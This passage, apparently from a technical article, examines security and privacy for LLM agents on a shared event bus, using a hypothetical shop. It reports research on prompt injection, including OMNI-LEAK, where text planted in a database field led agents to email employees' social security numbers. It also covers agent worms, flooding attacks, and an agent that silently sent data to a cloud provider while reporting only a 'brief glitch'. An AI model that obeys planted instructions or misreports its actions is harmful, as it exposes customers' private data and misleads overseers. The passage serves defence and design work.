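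In a simpler design, agents would write to a temporary topic, and a program would copy approved messages to the main log. That program could check each message's format, but not the message in context. On a fork, a test can run a copy of the consumer over the agent's messages and everything around them. For the shop, this would be a copy of the payment service, connected to a stand-in for the payment provider so that no money moves. The test could catch a request with a missing amount, a second refund for the same charge, or a batch that pays out more in a minute than the shop normally pays in a day. It would miss a well-formed refund request based on a customer's lie.

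Bhat and colleagues compared Bolt with Kafka, a real event bus, but they tested mistakes and heavy load, not attacks. In one experiment, they put a schema error in one of the restocking messages that an agent published for a supply chain. On Kafka, the message crashed the program that read it. With Bolt, the test on the fork exposed the error, and the program kept running.

In another experiment, an agent searched a million sensor readings for anomalies while another program processed new readings as they arrived. On Kafka, the program's mean delay was 14 times as long when the agent was reading data as when the agent was waiting for its model to respond. Its 99th-percentile delay, which only one message in a hundred exceeds, was 130 times as long. With Bolt, the agent didn't slow the program down, because it read from a fork on a separate broker.

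These features provide correctness and isolation, but they don't stop an attacker who can publish directly to the main log. The operator must also decide who may promote a fork. A fooled agent would approve its own false messages, and a second agent reviewing them could believe the same planted text, so it is safer for ordinary code to run the test and decide.

While a fork is a candidate for promotion, consumers can't read the main log past the point where the fork began. If the agent hung, it would block them indefinitely, so Bolt can delete the fork after a time limit, which was half a second in the test. A hijacked agent could presumably still delay consumers repeatedly by creating one fork after another.

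### Messages that stop a consumer

Without a test like this, a single broken message can block a partition of a topic. Suppose a request in refund-requests gives the amount as a word instead of a number. The payment service crashes while reading it, and its replacement reads the same message and crashes too. All later requests in that partition have to wait, including valid ones.

The usual remedy is a quarantine topic, also called a dead-letter topic. The consumer catches the error, copies the message there along with its original topic, partition, offset and the reason for the failure, then saves its offset and moves on. It should do this only when the message itself is faulty. If the payment provider is down, every request fails, and the consumer should pause and retry instead of quarantining every refund.

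Skipping a message can cause errors later. If an unreadable message in orders recorded that the bank had already returned a customer's money, the refund agent would treat the charge as unrefunded and might refund it again. The consumer should therefore hold back other messages about the same order until someone has dealt with the faulty one.

An agent rarely crashes on strange text, but a message can still stall it. A complaint may be too long for the model, or the model's provider may refuse to process it, as Anthropic refused some of Santos-Grueiro's test runs. The shop may pay for every retry, so the consumer should quarantine the message after, say, three failures. Outsiders can put text in the quarantine topic on purpose, so a person or a model without tools should review it.

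### Floods and model costs

An ordinary program processes a message for a tiny fraction of a cent, but an agent costs more because it may call its model several times. Suppose the triage agent spends 3 cents on each complaint, and each of the three agents that read its summary spends 2 cents. If a script submits 100,000 complaints overnight, the shop pays 100,000 × ($0.03 + 3 × $0.02) = $9,000, two-thirds of it for the three downstream agents.

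An attacker can also make each message take more computing power and model tokens to process. One version of the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested makes infected agents waste both. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes an attack called CORBA, in which harmless-looking instructions make agents send each other useless messages until they can no longer work together. Yang and colleagues found little other direct evidence on attacks that make shared agents unavailable, so it is hard to say how well such attacks would work on a bus.

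The shop's web server should limit the number of complaints per account. A limit at the broker would also slow down honest customers, because they all reach the broker through the same client. To stop loops, code can put a hop count in each message's envelope, set to one more than the largest count among the messages the agent read. An ordinary refund has at most three hops, from complaint to summary to digest to refund request, so code can safely quarantine any message with a count above five.

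Software outside the model should also enforce a daily spending limit for each agent. But an attacker who used up the triage agent's budget would stop refunds for everyone. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping separate budgets for logged-in customers and anonymous visitors.

### Recovery

Suppose the shop learns on Thursday that billing never verified the charge in Monday's complaint. Yang and colleagues point out that stopping the spread doesn't undo what has already happened, and they found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

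The shop first has to remove the triage agent's write permission, which prevents new summaries but leaves the false one in the topic. It also has to pause every agent that may have read the false summary, and the payment service, because a false refund request may be waiting there. The shop has to end the pause before the retention period runs out, or genuine complaints will expire unread.

Next, the shop has to find every message derived from the complaint. If agents' messages have provenance records, software can look up every message that lists the complaint as an input, then every message that lists one of those, and so on. Here the search finds the summary, then the digest, draft reply and refund request made from it, then every refund decision the agent made after reading the digest. Most of these decisions were probably correct, but someone has to check them.

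Without provenance records, software by Xie and colleagues can still reconstruct an error's path from old message logs. It splits messages into single claims and links each claim to others that support or contradict it. When the software ran live and blocked suspect claims, it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. It would presumably miss some claims that agents had reworded or combined. Correcting an error sooner also limits the work based on it. In one test, agents had done an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on the error when it was corrected at the second step, and 3.9 rounds when it was corrected at the sixth.

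The shop can't edit the false summary, because a topic only allows new messages at the end. It can publish a message that withdraws the summary by its identifier, but this works only if every consumer is programmed to process withdrawals. The shop also has to correct the agents' memories, notes and configuration files. Restarting an agent is not enough, since the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested survives in a file that the agent loads at every start. Rebuilding each affected agent from a clean copy is safer.

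Finally, the agents can reread the affected messages with the false ones left out. Idempotency keys prevent the payment service from repeating refunds. But a model may decide differently the second time and refuse a refund that an honest customer has already received. The shop can first rehearse on a severed fork, another kind of AgileLog fork, which receives nothing new from the main log. It would start the fork just before the false summary, add the later messages without the false ones, and compare the agent's new decisions with the old. Bolt can't promote a severed fork, so the rehearsal can't change the real log by accident. A person can then review the decisions that changed and ask the payment provider to reverse any wrongful refunds. The shop can't recall emails it has already sent, but it can send corrections.

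## Sensitive data in shared streams

The payment provider may be able to reverse a wrongful refund, but the shop can't take back private information that someone has already read. Suppose customer 42 complains that the shop charged her twice for a blood-glucose monitor. She adds that a doctor diagnosed her with diabetes last month and that her employer doesn't know, and she asks the shop to call her mobile number. The refund depends only on the double charge, but the agents read the whole message and may repeat any of it.

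### Where the complaint ends up

| Place | What it receives | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The whole complaint, plus anything else in the agent's input, such as order records | The provider, within the limits of its contract |
| Output topics | The summary, the draft reply and the digest | Every consumer with read permission |
| Tool calls | Details the model chose to include, such as a search phrase | Whoever runs the tool |
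| Agent memory | Notes for later cases | The agent, while it handles other customers |
| Traces | The agent's input, its tool calls and often its reasoning | Engineers, and any outside monitoring company |
| Quarantine topic | An exact copy, if the message failed | Whoever deals with failed messages |

A trace is a step-by-step record of an agent's run, which engineers use to find faults. Operators can easily forget to secure traces and quarantine topics because neither is part of the shop's normal work. An operator who has restricted customer-messages may have left the quarantine topic open to every engineer, even though faulty complaint messages go there in full, including any medical diagnosis.

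In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, describes an agent's tool calls to internet services as partial outputs and warns that the company responsible for the data may not notice them. It also discusses an agent that remembers past complaints to answer later ones better. If all customers share one memory, a customer who plants instructions could extract details about another. The AEPD therefore suggests dividing memory by purpose, case and user.

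Monitoring also creates copies of messages. In the home-automation system that Zhan and colleagues tested, the software streams every message between agents to a mirror topic so that a person can follow the traffic through Telegram. This gives an outside company a copy of messages that otherwise travel over a private network. The agents also pasted whole files into their messages when a reference to a shared file would have been enough.

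An agent can disclose a fact without stating it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites research in which web agents revealed private facts through their clicks and page visits. On a bus, an agent's choice of topic can also reveal private facts. If the triage agent forwards the complaint to a topic called diabetes-supplies, anyone who can see the customer number in the envelope learns something about her health, even if the payload is encrypted.

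### What leaves the local network

An agent that uses a hosted model sends its input to the model over the internet. To measure how much data leaves a home, Zhan and colleagues recorded all network traffic on the small computer that connects their agents to the lights and switches. In ten minutes it handled 280 operations, mostly sensor readings, and sent nothing to outside addresses. Ten calls to OpenAI's service sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses. For the same type of action, cloud control sent about 3,244 bytes over the internet, while local control used about 805 bytes, all within the private network.

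The result of zero covers only the device traffic. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so those companies presumably still received any sensor readings the agents reasoned about. Zhan and colleagues also say that the two workloads didn't match, so the comparison shows only a general direction. Byte counts are also a poor measure of sensitivity, since customer 42's complaint would fit in about 300 bytes.

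A second test showed how data can leave unnoticed. The researchers sent the agent on the phone a 109 KB file of sensor data, which was too long for its model. The model returned an error, so the agent's software automatically sent the work to Anthropic's cloud service. The user received no notice, the agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the messages on the MQTT broker looked normal. The researchers discovered the switch because they were recording network traffic, which included ten lookups of Anthropic's internet address, up from none before.

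Zhan and colleagues describe the phone's model as local in this test, but their equipment list gives that agent's model as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts. The data may therefore have moved from one outside provider to another, which would still be a problem for a company that has a contract with only one of them. This was a single test, but the fallback is ordinary software behaviour, and an attacker could trigger it by publishing a very long message. Zhan and colleagues recommend blocking the fallback for sensitive data or recording each use of it, though they tested neither. An operator can also block every model provider except the approved one at the firewall, and send overlong messages to the quarantine topic.

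### Leaks in ordinary work

Agents often disclose too much even without an attack. In the 20 realistic tasks of *ToolMinimize* (2026), between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained sensitive data that the task didn't require, depending on the model. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the share from 82% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 88% to 50% for Claude, but only from 81% to 76% for Llama.

Agents also share unnecessary sensitive data with each other. For *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only three. Five models from 2024 did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in the final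 answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

| Where the data appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of two agents | 46.7% |
| Anywhere, two agents | 68.9% |

Using two agents made the final answers cleaner but increased the total exposure. In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but the messages or memory contained unnecessary data. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, checking only the final answers would have missed about 61% of the leaking runs (41.7 / 68.9). In one healthcare workflow, an agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

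In the main test, messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones, so attacks made almost no difference. A smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, found rates of only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but its leak rate was about as high without them. Differences between the tasks seem a likelier cause, so the exact rates probably wouldn't carry over to the shop.

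El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as a leak whenever an agent sends another agent more data than it needs. Many of these leaks would be harmless, and the researchers don't claim that every one is a breach. On an event bus, the extra data is more exposed because every consumer of the topic can read it.

On a set of tasks without attacks, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left leaks between agents and in memory at 31%, because it didn't inspect them. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a program that checks messages and memory entries and masks every field the task doesn't require. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The program relied on a list of necessary fields supplied with each scenario, and a shop would have to write such lists itself. Forbidding agents to share any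 sensitive data reduced task completion much more, to between 35% and 65% in a separate test of 50 scenarios.

### A leak that access control didn't stop

An attacker can get an agent to fetch data that its task doesn't involve. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a company's staff database. A coordinating agent passed questions to a database agent and could ask a third agent to send emails. One table was open to all staff, and a private one held employees' social security numbers. The access control worked as intended and let the database agent read the private table only when the person asking had permission.

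The attacker lacked that permission but could put text into a department name in the open table. When an authorized user asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent read the planted text. In successful attacks, it then fetched the social security numbers and told the coordinator to send them to the attacker, and the third agent sent the email. There were 3,000 runs per model, with databases of three sizes. The table gives the average number of questions per successful leak, as a range over the three databases.

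| Model | Attacker knows the database's layout | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 1 leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the layout helped a little, and the size of the database made no consistent difference. Claude Sonnet 4 had a perfect record until the system was changed. It sometimes obeyed when the planted text asked it to copy the numbers into the open table instead of emailing them. When Sonnet was the coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the planted instruction, so Sonnet received nothing that looked suspicious.

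Naik and colleagues didn't test whether inspecting the final answer would have caught the leak, but that check would probably have come too late, because the email goes out before the coordinator answers the user. They recommend checking every message between agents and alerting a person immediately. They also calculate that a model that leaks once in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. The calculation assumes that each person asks one question per day and that every question comes from an authorized user and touches the planted text, so a real company would probably have more time.

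The experiment used a database, but Naik and colleagues mention that an attacker could plant the text through a customer complaint, and the same method would work on the shop's bus. A program that enforced secrecy labels would block the email, because its recipient isn't allowed to see the numbers. The shop could also base access on both the question and the person asking it. A question about Mark's department requires only the open table, and an agent limited to that table would have had no social security numbers to send.

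### Keeping private details from the agent

European law requires data minimization, which means using only the personal data needed for a purpose. The AEPD applies this to each step of an agent's work. In its example of an agent that answers emails, the step that checks spelling doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the email doesn't need to analyse the text. The shop can do something similar on its bus in five main ways.

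| Protection | What the agent can still do | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate topics by sensitivity | Its full job on the topics it may read | Private details that customers type into an ordinary complaint |
| Removing fields before the agent reads | Any task that doesn't require those fields | Details in the remaining free text |
| Automatic detection and redaction | Understand most complaints | Reworded facts, and harmless details that identify someone in combination |
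| Replacing values with stand-ins | Recognize the same customer in several messages | Free text, and the history attached to each stand-in |
| Encrypting fields | Pass a value on to a program that has the key | The topic, time and size of the message, and everything the agent decrypts |

Ordinary Kafka permissions are enough to restrict access to sensitive data kept in separate topics. For example, code can sort complaints by product so that only a few trained employees can read those about medical devices. But if a customer mentions her diabetes while complaining about a kettle, her complaint goes to the ordinary topic. Each sensitive topic also needs a quarantine topic with the same restrictions.

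Removing fields is the most reliable of the five, because an agent can't disclose what it never received. Code can copy the orders topic to a second topic, leaving out addresses and phone numbers. Sometimes the agent doesn't need the record. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on a guest list, where the organizer can answer yes or no without sharing the list. The shop could likewise give its agent a tool that reports only whether a charge is a duplicate.

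Free text is harder to redact because code can't know in advance where the private details are. In May 2026 Confluent announced a function for Flink SQL that searches text for personal data and can mask it, remove it or replace it with a hash. Confluent offered it as an Early Access feature for evaluation and testing, not production. By default the function accepts every detection, however uncertain, so it may remove too much. It can also report what it finds without redacting anything, but the report contains the personal data, so a developer who sends it to a monitoring topic is publishing a list of customers' names and phone numbers. Anyone can recover a hashed ten-digit phone number by hashing all ten billion possibilities and looking for a match, unless the hash includes a secret key.

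Detection works best on names and numbers. In the labelled test data that El Yagoubi and colleagues used, matching known markers and fixed formats found only 18% of leaks, because models mostly rephrased the private facts. A language model that judged the meaning found 93%, but it also flagged 6% of harmless text. Confluent's function uses trained models, so it should do better than fixed formats, but it looks for items such as names and email addresses and may miss a phrase like "diagnosed last month". Snowflake's *AI_REDACT for automated redaction of PII (General availability)* (2025) shows the same problem in a similar function, with an example that replaces a man's name, email address and city with placeholders but keeps the word "he".

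One detail reveals little, but several together can identify a person. Suppose a shop has 200,000 customers, of whom one in 500 lives in a particular town and one in 400 has bought a glucose monitor. If the two facts are unrelated, about 200,000 / (500 × 400) = 1 customer fits both. A redacted complaint that mentions the town's swimming pool and the monitor then points to a single customer, although neither detail is a name or a number. An agent with access to several topics could make this connection without anyone planning it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, ranks inferences from combined data and inferences across sessions as the two least protected risks. Of the governance methods it covers, only information-flow control addresses both.

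Replacing a value with a stand-in keeps more of it usable. Code swaps the customer's phone number for a random string, called a token (unrelated to the tokens that carry permissions), and stores the pair in a protected table. The agent can see that three complaints come from the same number, and can pass the token to a program that makes the call. It can't judge the number itself, such as whether the area code matches the delivery address, unless code does the comparison. The program that reverses the swap should not return the real number to the agent, because planted text could get the agent to request it.

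If a customer has the same pseudonym in every topic, all her events can be linked, so one complaint that contains her name identifies the rest. Using a different pseudonym in each topic prevents this, but then the agent can't follow a customer from one topic to another. The AEPD recommends single-use pseudonyms for dealings with outside services, so that no service can build a profile.

Encrypting a field hides it from the broker, from backups and from every consumer without the key. An agent without the key can pass the encrypted value along but can't reason about its contents. Once the agent has the key, the decrypted text goes into its input and on to the model provider. Encryption is a good choice for the phone number, which the triage agent never has to read, but it does little to protect the complaint's text, which the agent must read.

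The shop could combine these measures. The web form could ask for the phone number in a separate field, which the server encrypts, and a redaction step could mask any numbers left in the text. The complaint would still mention diabetes when the triage agent reads it, but the agent could return only a reason from a fixed list, as in the refund design, so that no later topic receives the diagnosis. The diagnosis would still appear in the agent's traces, and in the provider's logs if the provider keeps any. Where several systems share one model, the AEPD advises not storing the text of requests and answers at the model, and keeping any necessary records separately for each purpose.

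### Deleting from a log that nobody edits

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, customer 42 can ask the shop to erase her data, for instance when the shop no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that the shop must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The shop can therefore probably keep its record of refunding charge 5512, but it would struggle to justify keeping the diagnosis.

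In 2025, 32 European data-protection authorities examined how organizations handle requests to erase personal data, and 764 organizations responded. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The authorities rated overall compliance as average. Three of the seven recurring problems apply directly to an event bus: organizations had trouble setting retention periods and deleting data from backups, and some relied on ineffective anonymization instead of deleting the data.

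Kafka's closest equivalent to deleting a single old message is compaction, a setting that keeps only the latest message for each key. Publishing an empty message under a key eventually removes that key's earlier messages. Compaction works for a topic of current addresses, but in customer-messages, with the customer number as the key, it would delete every complaint except each customer's latest.

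The simplest way to limit the exposure of sensitive data is to keep messages for a short time. With a 30-day limit, a customer's complaint is deleted about a month after it arrives, whether or not the customer asks for deletion. A shorter limit exposes less data but leaves less time to recover from an outage or to test a new model on old messages. Backups need a limit too. The European Data Protection Board says it may issue further guidance on how quickly organizations must erase data from backups, so they can't yet be sure how long a delay is acceptable.

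Destroying an encryption key erases a customer's data faster than deleting the messages. The web server encrypts each customer's messages with a separate key, stored outside the bus. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop destroys that customer's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. This fails if a backup of the key survives. The server must also encrypt the complaint's text as well as the name and phone number, so every consumer that reads complaints needs access to the keys.

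Neither method erases what the agents wrote. Suppose the complaint arrives on 1 March, and the triage agent decrypts it that day and writes a summary. On 10 March the customer asks for erasure, and the shop destroys her key. The summary, the draft reply, the traces and any note in the agent's memory are still readable because they aren't encrypted with her key. The 30-day limit on customer-messages doesn't apply to these copies either, because each topic has its own limit and memory may have none.

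Code can encrypt a summary with the customer's key before publishing it, so that destroying the key erases the summary too. This works for text about one customer, but a digest of 50 complaints can't depend on one customer's key, so it should contain only totals, such as the number of double charges that week. The shop can use provenance records to trace existing copies and delete them where possible. The AEPD expects companies to design an agent's memory and logs from the start so that people can exercise their right to erasure. It suggests measures such as searchable memory, expiry dates and the option to turn off long-term memory for risky tasks.

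Removing the name from a summary isn't a substitute for deletion. A note about a customer with newly diagnosed diabetes who paid twice for a monitor on 1 March still identifies her to anyone who can search the orders. A version-controlled archive also complicates deletion, because a line removed from the current version stays in the history. After their main tests, Zhan and colleagues added an agent that copies important events from the mirrored messages into such an archive.

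The shop should destroy the key before it deletes the derived copies. If it clears the agent's memory while the complaint is still readable, an engineer who replays customer-messages the next day will put the diagnosis back. The shop should also check that restoring a backup doesn't bring back the key or the copies.

Erasure also conflicts with keeping evidence. The AEPD notes that logs protect people by making an agent's actions traceable, but also put them at risk by collecting personal data. Provenance records should therefore point to a message without copying its text. Idempotency keys, which outlast the messages, should contain a charge number such as 5512 and never a customer's name or purchase.
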